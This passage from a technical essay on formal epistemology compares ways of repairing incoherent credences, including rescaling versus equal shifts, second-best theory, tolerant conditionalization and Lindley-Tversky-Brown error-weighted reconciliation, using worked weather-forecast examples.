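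−ln *x* + (*x* + *y* − 1).

By this measure, rescaling improves the beliefs whatever the weather, but moving to 0.7 and 0.3 can make them worse. The logarithmic score in the previous section treats the false proposition differently, which is why its nearest coherent pair was about 0.71 and 0.29.

| Credences | Brier, rain | Brier, no rain | Kullback-Leibler, rain | Kullback-Leibler, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
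| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.423 | 1.116 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.405 | 1.099 |

The two rules differ by only about three percentage points for the forecaster, but the gap can be much wider. Pettigrew imagines an epidemiologist, Amira, who has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and credence 0.1 that it will not. The equal shift gives her credences of 0.7 and 0.3, while rescaling gives her 0.83 and 0.17. With two propositions, rescaling gives more extreme credences than the equal shift when the original credences add up to less than 1, and less extreme ones when they add up to more.

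The rules also treat small credences very differently. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.8 in rain, 0.4 in a dry day and 0.03 in snow, and exactly one of these must happen. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would push the credence in snow below zero. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the forecaster becomes certain that it will not snow just because the other two credences were too high. The total Brier score improves even if it does snow, but it is strange to become certain of something by correcting an inconsistency. Rescaling gives about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, which leaves some credence in snow.

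### When neither measure seems better

Suppose the forecaster has no reason to prefer one measure to the other. As shown in the previous section, the coherent pairs that are certain to improve the Brier score have a credence in rain between about 0.684 and 0.707. For the Kullback-Leibler score, the range is about 0.655 to 0.673. These ranges do not overlap, so no coherent pair is certain to improve both scores.

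Some incoherent pairs of credences improve both the Brier score and the Kullback-Leibler score whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.37 in no rain do this, although they still add up to 1.12. The improvements are small, at 0.0006 on the Brier score if it rains and 0.002 on the Kullback-Leibler score if it does not. A forecaster who wants a guaranteed improvement on both scores can therefore move part of the way toward coherence, but has to stop before reaching it.

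Other agents have no alternative, near or far, that is certain to improve both their logarithmic and spherical scores. One is Phil, from Pettigrew's *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018), who has the credences of 0.9 and 0.2 that failed Konek's test for those scores. Such cases matter because of an objection from the philosopher Aaron Bronfman, who holds that showing Phil to be irrational requires a single alternative that is better by every acceptable measure, not a different one for each.

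Pettigrew's version of the objection depends on what it means for several accuracy measures to be acceptable. If one of two measures is correct but nobody knows which, Phil faces four possibilities, because the proposition may be true or false and either measure may be the correct one. No alternative credences are more accurate than his in all four. If accuracy is instead vague, one set of credences is definitely more accurate than another only when every acceptable measure agrees, so no alternative is definitely more accurate than Phil's. If every agent may choose a measure, Phil's credences are faulty by whichever one he picks, but Pettigrew thinks it is too much to demand that he pick one.

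Pettigrew tries to avoid this problem by arguing that the Brier score is the only acceptable measure. Part of the argument is that distance should be symmetric, so that the distance from one set of credences to another equals the distance back. Only squared distance has this property in the family of divergences that Pettigrew considers. Pettigrew arrives at that family using the idea of calibration, the match between credences and the frequency with which predictions come true. On this view, an agent's inaccuracy is the distance from its credences to perfectly calibrated ones plus the distance from those to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* records the objection that only mathematical convenience favors adding the two distances rather than combining them in some other way.

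There is also a serious argument for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Choosing the nearest credences that fit the evidence under this divergence gives the standard rule for learning from evidence, while doing the same under squared distance gives rules that many philosophers find defective. An agent that cares about learning as well as consistency might reasonably prefer the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which corrects credences by rescaling them. The choice of measure remains disputed, so an agent that uses either one is relying on that choice as well as on its own credences.

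### Mending one conflict at a time

Both rules assume that exactly one proposition in a list is true. Real beliefs overlap, and dividing by a total makes no sense when one proposition includes another. An agent with overlapping beliefs may instead repair whatever conflict it notices.

Suppose a second forecaster has credences of 0.5 in heavy rain, 0.5 in light rain, 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day. Heavy and light rain are mutually exclusive and cover every case of rain, so the credences in them should add up to the credence in rain, but they add up to 1.0 instead of 0.6. The forecaster notices this and raises the credence in rain to 1.0.

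That removes the conflict, but the credences in rain and a dry day now sum to 1.4, up from 1.0. The squared distance to the nearest coherent credences rises from 0.064 to 0.096, so the correction makes the beliefs more incoherent overall. It also makes them much less accurate if the day turns out dry.

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Rain | Dry | Squared distance to coherence | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if dry |
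|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| After raising "rain" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.66 | 1.86 |
| After also lowering "dry" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

In the last row, the forecaster fixes the new conflict by lowering the credence in a dry day to zero. All the beliefs are now coherent, but the forecaster has become certain of rain without learning anything about the weather, and the score on a dry day has doubled. The forecaster could instead lower the credence in "rain" back to 0.6, but that would restore the original credences and the original conflict. A forecaster who kept alternating between raising and lowering the credence in "rain" would never finish.

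A different local correction of the same conflict works well. It closes the gap of 0.4 between the credence in rain and the sum of the other two by moving all three beliefs equally, to 0.367 in heavy rain, 0.367 in light rain and 0.733 in rain. This improves the Brier score by 0.053 in any weather and reduces the squared distance to coherence from 0.064 to 0.011. It also creates a new conflict, because the credences in rain and a dry day now add up to 1.133. So the earlier correction did harm because it put the whole change on a single belief, not because it created a new conflict.

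Pettigrew argues for squared distance based on how it handles overlapping propositions. In the example, two coherent experts have credences in a flu pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in one year or the other. One method combines their credences in the three exclusive propositions, then adds the results for 2019 and 2020 to get the fourth. The other finds the coherent credences closest to both experts on all four propositions. The two methods agree under squared distance, but under the Kullback-Leibler divergence they give 0.743 and 0.728 for a pandemic in one of the two years.

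This advantage disappears when the agent is incoherent, because minimizing squared distance can then also give different answers depending on which beliefs the agent includes. If the second forecaster corrects only the credences in heavy rain, light rain and a dry day, the equal shift implies a credence of 0.733 in rain. If the forecaster includes "rain" as a fourth belief, its credence in the nearest coherent set is 0.68.

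### The theory of the second best

The theory of the second best, from economics, is a general explanation of why meeting one more requirement can make matters worse. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered how to maximize a quantity, such as welfare, under a constraint. The best solution satisfies several conditions, each of which fixes a relationship between the variables. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an obstacle prevents one of these conditions from holding, the best solution still available will generally violate the others too.

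The second forecaster's beliefs follow this pattern. Coherence requires the credence in rain to equal the total for heavy and light rain, and also to equal 1 minus the credence in a dry day. If the forecaster can change only the credence in rain, setting it to 1.0 satisfies the first requirement and leaves a squared distance to coherence of 0.096. Setting it to 0.6 satisfies the second and leaves 0.064. Setting it to 0.733 satisfies neither requirement but leaves the smallest squared distance, 0.053.

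Daoust's *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (2024) gives a case that fits the economists' mathematics more closely. Anna has credences in *A*, *B* and not-*B*. She knows that *A* and *B* are independent and that the chance that both are true is 0.5. Her distance from the ideal is the sum of two squared gaps: one between 0.5 and the product of her credences in *A* and *B*, and one between 1 and the total of her credences in *B* and not-*B*. Daoust first limits her to certain combinations of credences. She can still reach the ideal under this constraint, with credences of 0.772 in *A*, 0.648 in *B* and 0.352 in not-*B*.

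Daoust then adds an obstacle that rules these credences out. Anna's best available credences are now 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, which are 0.0198 from the ideal. Her credences in *B* and not-*B* add up to only 0.936. If she made them add up to 1, she could get no closer to the ideal than about 0.0245, so she does better by leaving a small incoherence in place.

The obstacle in this example is an equation chosen to suit the mathematics, and it would be hard to find a thinker who faces it. The theory's constraints restrict which credences an agent can hold together. Daoust also concedes that the theory does not easily represent a limit on how many steps of reasoning an agent can perform, which is a bounded agent's main difficulty.

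Other philosophers have used the idea more loosely. Joshua DiPaolo argues that if agents are not fully coherent, other features of a perfect believer, such as steadfastness during disagreement, may no longer be desirable. Daoust replies that this treats the ideal as a list of features, while the economists' theorem is about relationships between continuous quantities. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel concludes that thinkers who cannot follow one principle of rationality may have to violate others to be as rational as they can, though she allows in a footnote that the resemblance to the economic theory may be superficial. Her earlier paper *Should I pretend I'm perfect?* (2017) concludes that the rules ideal agents use to form new beliefs do not always give the best results for non-ideal agents.

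These counterexamples show that partial corrections can do harm, not that they usually do. According to *The Epistemology of Second Best*, it is unclear whether a partial move toward the ideal makes things better or worse. For credences, satisfying one more requirement does not reliably improve accuracy, but moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences improves it at every step, for the scoring rules covered by the proof in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*. Daoust similarly distinguishes closeness to the ideal from the number of its conditions that an agent satisfies, and notes that second-best problems do not arise when an agent can optimize each variable independently of the others.

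This is a good reply for an agent that can change every belief in a conflict, but it is weaker when some of the beliefs are fixed. If the agent can change only one belief, no change is certain to make its beliefs more accurate. For example, suppose the second forecaster can change only the credence in rain. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.733 reduces the incoherence but makes the beliefs less accurate if the day is dry, while lowering it makes them less accurate if it rains.

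### When the conflict is not real

All these corrections assume that the agent is right about how its beliefs are related, but a bounded agent can be wrong about that too. Suppose the credence of 0.8 was in rain at some point tomorrow, and the credence of 0.4 was in a dry afternoon. Both can be true, because it may rain only in the morning, so the credences are coherent. They imply a probability of 0.2 that it rains but the afternoon is dry, 0.6 that it rains in the afternoon, and 0.2 that it doesn't rain at all.

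A forecaster who misreads the second proposition as "no rain" will think the two probabilities conflict and change them to 0.7 and 0.3. Together, these new values imply a zero probability of rain followed by a dry afternoon.

| What happens | Probability | Score for 0.8 and 0.4 | Score for 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, but a dry afternoon | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Rain in the afternoon | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
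| No rain at all | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The correction worsens the score by 0.02 on average under the forecaster's original probabilities, exactly as much as it would have improved the score if the conflict had been real.

An agent that is unsure whether a conflict is real can correct only part of it. Let *q* be the probability that the conflict is real, and suppose the original credences are reasonable if it is not. Moving a fraction *λ* of the way from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 gains 0.02(2*λ* − *λ*²) if the conflict is real, and costs 0.02*λ*² on average if it is not. The overall average gain is

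0.02(2*qλ* − *λ*²),

which is largest when *λ* equals *q*. So a forecaster who is 90 percent sure of the conflict should make 90 percent of the correction, moving to 0.71 and 0.31. If the probability that the conflict is real is below one half, a full correction does more harm than good on average.

Checking whether the conflict is real may be better than making a partial correction. At even odds, the best partial correction gains 0.005 on average, and a check that settled the question would gain 0.01. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, uses the example of dividing a restaurant bill. People who sometimes make mistakes are right to check the result, even though an ideal agent would waste its time by doing so. But Schwarz doubts that DiPaolo has identified when such precautions are appropriate. An agent may be prone to mistakes without having any reason to suspect it, or may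 have reason to suspect a mistake that it could not have made. The formula above uses the agent's own probability that the conflict is real, so it helps only an agent that has some idea of how often it misreads its beliefs.

Even when beliefs really do conflict, an agent can reject the wrong one. Trpin and Justin simulated agents that receive unreliable evidence and treat a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong. (They use "coherence" in a broader sense, for how well a set of beliefs fits together.) This policy tended to make the agents' beliefs more accurate when the errors in the evidence were random, but to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased, probably because biased reports can agree with one another and make an accurate report look like the mistake.

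## Learning new evidence while beliefs are still incoherent

So far the forecaster has corrected credences without new evidence about the weather. Suppose it now starts to rain. The credence in rain goes from 0.8 to 1 and the credence in no rain goes from 0.4 to 0, so the two no longer conflict. Other beliefs are harder to settle. For example, incoherent credences can lead to several different answers about how likely wind is now that it is raining.

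### One question, three answers

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. An agent that becomes certain of *B*, and learns nothing else, moves to its old credence in *A* given *B*:

new credence in *A* = old credence in *A* and *B* / old credence in *B*.

A coherent forecaster might have credences of 0.5 in rain with wind, 0.3 in rain without wind, 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. When it rains, the credence in wind becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

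Now change the credence in rain to 0.9 and the credence in no rain to 0.1. The two kinds of rain should add up to 0.9, but they add up to only 0.8. Strictly speaking, conditionalization is undefined for this forecaster, because the rule presupposes coherent credences. There are at least three ways to imitate it:

| Method | Calculation | New credence in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the credence in rain | 0.5/0.9 | 0.556 |
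| Divide by the sum of the parts | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) | 0.625 |
| Make the nearest coherent correction, then conditionalize | 0.54/0.88 | 0.614 |

The last row uses squared distance. Under that measure, the nearest coherent credences are 0.54 in rain with wind, 0.34 in rain without wind, 0.88 in rain and 0.12 in no rain.

Dividing by the credence in rain leaves the forecaster incoherent, because it gives 0.556 for wind and 0.333 for no wind, which add up to 0.889 rather than 1. The two methods can also give answers that are much further apart. With credences of 0.3 in rain with wind, 0.1 in rain without wind and 0.8 in rain, dividing by the credence in rain gives 0.375 for wind, while dividing by the sum of the parts gives 0.75.

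The usual arguments for conditionalization don't settle which of these methods to use. One of them, due to David Lewis, uses a Dutch strategy, which is a Dutch book with some bets made before the evidence arrives and some after. An example from De Bona and Staffel can be put in terms of weather. A forecaster has coherent credences of 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind, 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, but plans to have a credence of 0.4 in wind if it rains, instead of 0.5. A bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if it rains with wind, and another for $8 that pays $40 if it stays dry. If it stays dry, the forecaster gets back $40 of the $48 and loses $8. If it rains, the bookmaker buys from the forecaster, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if it is windy. The forecaster's new credence in wind makes that price fair. This ticket cancels the first one, so the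 forecaster again loses $8.

The Dutch book argument for conditionalization, as it stands, cannot distinguish an incoherent agent's good plans from its bad ones, because the agent faces a sure loss whatever it plans to do. Another argument shows that a coherent agent expects conditionalization to make it more accurate than any other rule would. But an agent has to calculate that expectation from its own credences, and it is unclear how to do so when they are incoherent.

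### A coin toss that reverses a ranking

Babic uses learning to challenge the idea that less incoherent agents are more rational. The challenge relies on comparative consistency, the principle that if one agent starts out less incoherent than another and both update diligently, no possible observation should leave the first more incoherent than the second. Otherwise, which agent counts as more rational would depend on luck.

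In Babic's example, two agents have opinions about a coin's chance of landing tails, *θ*, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Each agent's credences form a curve over these values, and a coherent curve must have a total area of 1. Agent 1's curve is 1/(1 − *θ*), which heavily favors tails. Agent 2's curve is 1/√(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), which favors a strong bias but is neutral about its direction.

The agents toss the coin once and update by the rule

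new curve = old curve × probability of the observed result given *θ*.

They multiply by *θ* after tails and by 1 − *θ* after heads, but omit the division by the total area that Bayes' rule ordinarily requires.

| | Area for agent 1 | Area for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π, about 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | π/2, about 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | π/2, about 1.57 |

Agent 2 is less incoherent than agent 1 before the toss and remains so if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, agent 1 becomes perfectly coherent, and so more coherent than agent 2, though neither agent did anything differently.

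The reversal occurs only because the agents don't divide by their totals. If they did, agent 2 would be coherent after either result and agent 1 only after heads, so agent 1 would never become more coherent than agent 2. Babic leaves out the division because it would erase the incoherence being compared. But without it, coherent agents become incoherent too. A flat curve has an area of 1 before the toss and 1/2 after it, whichever way the coin lands. The new area partly reflects how probable the agent thought the result was, which doesn't measure how well its beliefs fit together.

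Babic also defends the rule by arguing that an agent's probability for tails on the next toss should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterward. This requirement is reasonable, but it is no reason to leave out the division, since, as Babic acknowledges, the predictions are the same either way.

Still, a similar reversal can happen with ordinary credences and no infinite areas. Consider two forecasters:

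| | Rain, wind | Rain, no wind | Rain | Dry, wind | Dry, no wind | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In absolute distance, Ana's credences are 0.1 from coherence and Ben's are 0.05. Suppose each updates by dividing by their old credence in what they learn. If they learn that the day is dry, Ana's new credences are 0.5 in wind and 0.5 in no wind, which are coherent. Ben's are 0.4 and 0.5, which are 0.1 from coherence. If they learn that it rains, Ben becomes coherent and Ana is 0.111 away, slightly further than before.

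Ana's mistakes all concerned rain, so dry weather made them irrelevant. Comparative consistency therefore seems too strong a demand, because evidence can happen to bear on the part of an agent's beliefs that contains its mistakes. But Babic is right that how incoherent an agent is today is a poor guide to how incoherent it will be after learning something. If Ana and Ben divided by the sum of the parts instead, both would be coherent whatever the weather.

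### Tolerant conditionalization

De Bona and Staffel keep the aim of approximating coherence but extend conditionalization differently. They calculate the largest sure loss that an agent's present credences allow when stakes are capped, then recalculate it with the agent's plans for what to believe after each possible piece of evidence included. The increase is the agent's plan incoherence. An agent satisfies tolerant conditionalization if its plan incoherence is zero. For a coherent agent, this amounts to ordinary conditionalization.

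Their main example has two agents, Jane and Clara, with the same incoherent credences. In terms of weather, both have credences of 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind, 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. If it rains, Jane plans to assign 0.5 to wind and 0.5 to no wind, while Clara plans to assign 0.3 and 0.7. Both would end up coherent, but Jane's plan fits her present opinions better, since she currently thinks the two kinds of rain are equally likely.

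With stakes of up to $100, both already face a sure loss of $10. Jane's plan adds nothing to it, but a bookmaker who knows Clara's plan can take $23 from her:

- The bookmaker pays Clara $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains without wind.
- The bookmaker sells Clara a ticket for $63 that pays $70 if it rains.
- If it rains, the bookmaker pays Clara $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is windy.

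On a dry day, Clara has received $40 and spent $63. On a rainy day, she receives another $30 for the last ticket and $70 from her own, then pays out $100 whether or not it is windy. She loses $23 either way, so her plan incoherence is $13, or 0.13 with stakes of up to 1.

A plan passes the test exactly when it matches the conditional probability in one of the coherent sets of credences nearest to the agent's own in absolute distance. For Jane and Clara, the nearest sets keep the credence in rain at 0.9 and add a total of 0.1 to the credences in rain with wind and rain without wind, split in any proportion. So any planned credence in wind from 0.4/0.9 to 0.5/0.9, or 0.444 to 0.556, passes.

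For the forecaster with 0.5 in rain with wind and 0.3 in rain without wind, the same calculation gives a range from 0.556 to 0.667. Tolerant conditionalization therefore allows all three answers, 0.556, 0.614 and 0.625. It rules out keeping 0.5 as the new credence in wind, which Babic's undivided rule would recommend and which would add $5 to the sure loss. The test rules out less when the parts' sum is further from the whole. The forecaster with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 could adopt any credence in wind from 0.375 to 0.875, assuming a credence of 0.2 in no rain.

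Dividing by the credence in rain doesn't always pass. If Jane's credence in no rain were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the nearest coherent credences would be 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and only a plan of 0.5 would pass. Dividing by the credence in rain would give 0.444 and add about $4 to her sure loss. Dividing by the sum of the parts would give 0.5. For credences in these four propositions, dividing by the sum always passes, because the nearest coherent sets allow any split of the correction between the two parts, including one that preserves their ratio.

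De Bona and Staffel offer tolerant conditionalization as a standard for judging updates, not as instructions for making them. An agent can meet it by any method, and can have good reason to violate it. For example, if the forecaster discovers that the 0.5 and 0.3 came from the wrong row of a table and the right figures are 0.3 and 0.6, the credence in wind should then be 0.333, although the original credences ruled that out.

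The standard also applies when the agent learns nothing new. It then requires the agent to move to any one of the coherent sets nearest in absolute distance.

### What is proved about Bayes' rule

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) had reached a similar result by a different method in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*. They consider a bookmaker who has already quoted incoherent prices for a list of events, exactly one of which must happen. The bookmaker must now quote one more price and wants to avoid becoming easier to exploit. They measure exploitability by the gambler's rate of profit, which is the sure gain divided by the most the gambler could lose on the separate bets.

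Suppose the forecaster quotes $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains with wind, $30 for the same ticket on rain without wind, and $10 for one on no rain. A gambler who buys all three spends $90 and collects $100, a rate of profit of one ninth. The new price is for a called-off bet, which pays $100 if it rains with wind, pays nothing if it rains without wind, and refunds the buyer if it doesn't rain. This price represents the forecaster's credence in wind given rain.

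Call the three original credences *w* for rain with wind, *c* for rain without wind and *d* for no rain. When they add up to less than 1, the rate of profit stays the same as long as the new credence *x* satisfies

*w*/(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − *c*/(1 − *d*).

For this forecaster, the range is 0.556 to 0.667, the same as under tolerant conditionalization. Dividing by the sum of the parts, *w*/(*w* + *c*), always gives a value inside the range. Schervish and colleagues note that even incoherent forecasters can have reason to use Bayes' rule.

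*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) also gives ranges for credences that total more than 1, this time dividing the sure loss by the most the bookmaker could lose. With credences of 0.5 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind and 0.3 in no rain, the formula allows a credence in wind given rain anywhere from 0.429 to 0.714. Dividing 0.5 by the sum of the two rain credences gives 0.556, which is again within the range.

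These results show that adding a Bayesian conditional credence does not make an incoherent agent more exploitable, but they don't show that it makes the agent less exploitable. They also concern the prices the agent quotes before learning anything. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) warn against confusing coherent called-off prices with a rule for what to believe after learning the evidence.

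They do state a separate result about repeated learning. Suppose an agent is estimating an unknown quantity, such as a coin's bias, and its starting credences may be incoherent. The result requires that:

- the starting credences rule out no possible value of the quantity;
- the agent's probabilities for the data, given each value, are coherent and differ from one value to another;
- the observations are independent of each other once the value is fixed, and all follow the same distribution.

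If the agent keeps applying Bayes' rule, its incoherence shrinks to zero with probability 1, and its credences concentrate on the true value. Seidenfeld and colleagues use this result to describe how someone could learn the value of 2/π by sampling random points in a circle.

This is compatible with Babic's example, which compares two agents after a limited number of tosses. Agent 1 stays infinitely incoherent only while every toss lands tails, which becomes less likely as the tosses continue. The convergence result also requires the agent to divide its curve by the total area under it. Without that step, the area under the flat curve falls from 1 to 1/2 after one toss and continues toward zero, so the agent moves further from coherence as it learns more.

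### Repairing first or updating first

An agent could repair its credences and then conditionalize, or update on the evidence and then repair any remaining incoherence. Under squared distance, the order changes the result. Repairing first gives the forecaster a credence of 0.614 in wind. Updating first makes rain certain and leaves 0.5 for wind and 0.3 for no wind, and the repair then adds 0.1 to each, giving 0.6 and 0.4. Under the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, the nearest coherent correction preserves the ratio between the two credences, so both orders give 0.625 for wind.

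The choice between 0.614 and 0.625 is therefore another form of the dispute over how to measure distance. Accuracy doesn't settle it independently of that dispute. De Bona and Staffel point out that if an agent's starting credences stay fixed, no coherent plan is certain to be less accurate than another, so this comparison can't rule out even Clara's plan. They propose a stronger test, stability. A plan is stable if the agent could keep it while moving to coherent starting credences that fit the plan and are certain to be more accurate. Under the Brier score, only plans between about 0.610 and 0.616 are stable for the forecaster. Repairing first gives a stable plan, but dividing by the credence in rain or by the sum of the parts does not. However, the test uses the same squared errors that produced the 0.614, so someone who prefers the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no reason to accept its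 result.

Babic objects to repairing first for several reasons. It changes the agent's opinions without new evidence. It can also make statistical inference harder, because the total is often difficult to calculate and statisticians avoid calculating it until they have to. Sometimes the repair is impossible, since no finite number would rescale agent 1's curve to an area of 1. Statisticians still use such curves as starting points and often get usable results once data arrive.

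Babic adds that the area under a curve can be finite when the curve is drawn over one quantity and infinite when it is redrawn over another. This seems mistaken, because a proper change of variables preserves the area. Babic's example, a flat curve over every possible value of the log odds, has an infinite area both before and after the change.

The objection about computation matters most for a bounded agent. Once it rains, the forecaster can ignore every belief about dry weather and repair only those that still matter. With thousands of beliefs, that could save a lot of computation, but the forecaster may discard useful information. Suppose the 0.9 in rain and the 0.3 in rain without wind came from a reliable weather service, and the 0.5 in rain with wind was a guess. The guess should then rise to 0.6, which makes the credence in wind given rain 0.667. A forecaster who replaced the 0.9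 with certainty and kept no record of it could no longer make that correction.

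## Statistical models that treat inconsistent estimates as noisy measurements

When a guess is inconsistent with a reliable weather service's forecast, the guess should be corrected more. Statisticians work out how much to change each stated probability by treating it as a measurement that contains some error. Suppose a surveyor measures the corners of a triangular field as 61, 59 and 63 degrees. These add up to 183 degrees instead of the 180 in a triangle, so at least one is wrong. If the surveyor took all three readings with the same care, subtracting one degree from each gives the best estimate. If fog blurred the third reading, most of the correction should be made to that one.

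Lindley, Tversky and Brown applied this reasoning to beliefs in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a 1978 report that became a journal article the following year. They admit that the surveyor has an easier job, because a surveyor can measure an angle again and average the results, while a person who answers the same question twice is likely to remember the first answer.

### What the forecaster believes and what the weather will do

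Lindley and colleagues imagine an investigator who interprets a forecaster's stated probabilities, and who may be the forecaster in a more reflective mood. They assume that the forecaster has coherent underlying credences, and that the stated probabilities differ from these because people find it hard to put their opinions into numbers. The investigator can then try to infer either the underlying credences or whether the forecast event will happen.

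The internal approach aims to recover the forecaster's beliefs. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of any underlying credences, given the stated ones, is proportional to

(probability of stating these numbers given those underlying credences) × (prior probability of those underlying credences).

The corrected credence is the average of the resulting distribution. In one example, someone gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its negation. Lindley and colleagues convert these to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to allow for people judging probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely than those near one half. The log-odds are 0.41 for the event and −0.85 for its negation, and reversing the sign of the second gives another estimate for the event, 0.85. If the errors are equally large and the investigator has no strong prior opinion, the best estimate is about the average of the two, 0.63,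 which corresponds to probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The same calculation changes the forecaster's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.71 and 0.29.

Under the external approach, the investigator uses the stated numbers as evidence about the weather. Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 for rain and expects, from experience, that the forecaster's underlying log-odds for rain average 1 on rainy days and −1 on dry days, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in stating them have a standard deviation of 0.2, stated probabilities of 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are about 5.8 times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. The investigator's probability for rain should therefore be 0.85, which is higher than either of the forecaster's numbers implies. Lindley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a meteorologist says 0.6 before every rainy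 day and 0.4 before every dry one, so anyone who knows this can be sure of rain on hearing 0.6.

The external approach is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it requires knowing how the forecaster's opinions vary with the weather. The internal approach requires knowing only how large the errors are.

### Dividing the excess according to the errors

Suppose the errors in the stated credences are independent, average out to zero and follow a normal distribution. Let *q*ᵢ be a stated credence, *x*ᵢ its corrected value and σᵢ the standard deviation of its error. If the investigator has no strong prior opinion, the most probable underlying credences are those that minimize

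Σ (*q*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

while adding up to 1. At the minimum, (*q*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)/σᵢ² is the same for every credence, since otherwise shifting a little of the correction from one to another would lower the sum. Each correction is therefore proportional to the variance of the error:

*x*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − (total − 1) × σᵢ² / (sum of the variances).

If all the errors are the same size, this is the nearest coherent correction by squared distance.

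Now suppose the error in the forecaster's 0.8 credence in rain has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the error in the 0.4 credence in no rain has a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.0225, so 10 percent of the 0.2 excess (0.02) comes off the first credence and 90 percent (0.18) comes off the second. The corrected credences are 0.78 and 0.22.

| Correction | Typical error for rain | Typical error for no rain | Total expected squared error |
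|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.80 and 0.40) | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.0250 |
| Equal shares (0.70 and 0.30) | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.0125 |
| Weighted shares (0.78 and 0.22) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.0045 |

Equal sharing halves the total error but makes the better estimate worse, because it gives the unreliable 0.4 as much influence as the reliable 0.8. With two estimates, the better one gets worse whenever the larger standard deviation is more than about 1.7 times the smaller. The weighted correction improves both estimates, though the better one only slightly.

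The weights don't have to be exact. With these errors, both estimates improve on average as long as the forecaster subtracts less than 20 percent of the excess from the credence in rain. Between 20 and 74 percent, the credence in rain gets worse, but the total expected squared error still falls. Above 74 percent, the total is higher than it would be with no correction. A forecaster who mixed up the two error sizes would revise the credences to 0.62 and 0.38, raising the total from 0.025 to 0.0365.

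The weighted correction improves the beliefs on average, but it lacks the equal correction's guarantee. If the day turns out dry, credences of 0.78 and 0.22 have a Brier score of 1.22, worse than the original 1.00. Moving to these credences improves the expected score only if the chance of rain is above about 0.68.

Lindley and colleagues tried their method on a man who had estimated the probabilities that he would die of various causes. His answers added up to only 0.83, which they thought might be because death is an unpleasant subject. Sharing the missing 0.17 equally adds 0.034 to each estimate. If the errors are instead the same size in log-odds, probabilities closer to one half get larger corrections.

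| Cause of death | Stated | Equal errors in probability | Equal errors in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.24 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.11 |
| Other natural causes | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.24 |
| Accident, suicide and other unnatural causes | 0.08 | 0.114 | 0.09 |

When *n* estimates are equally reliable, equal sharing reduces the variance of each error by a fraction 1/*n*. The reduction is half for the forecaster's two numbers but only a fifth for these five, because the total gives less information about each number when more numbers contribute to it.

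### Errors that move together

The forecaster may have arrived at both numbers in the same mood or from the same weather map, so the errors may not be independent. In that case, each credence's share of the correction equals the covariance between its error and the total error, divided by the variance of the total error.

Suppose the standard deviations are still 0.05 and 0.15 but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both numbers tend to be too high together or too low together. The credence in rain is then reduced by 19 percent of the excess instead of 10 percent, and the corrected credences are 0.76 and 0.24. With a correlation of −0.5, they are 0.81 and 0.19. The credence in rain goes up, even though the original numbers added up to more than 1, because the excess probably came from the less reliable number, and when that number is too high the other tends to be too low. Lindley and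 colleagues think negative correlations are the most likely kind for a set of exclusive events, since people who raise one probability tend to lower another.

A forecaster might also overstate every probability by the same unknown amount. If that shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.1, on top of the two independent errors, the best correction is 0.73 and 0.27. The larger the shared bias is likely to be, the closer the best correction comes to adjusting both estimates by the same amount.

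Another kind of bias does not change the total. If a forecaster who dislikes rain adds 0.1 to the credence in rain and subtracts 0.1 from the credence in no rain, the two still add up to 1, so checking for coherence would not reveal the mistake.

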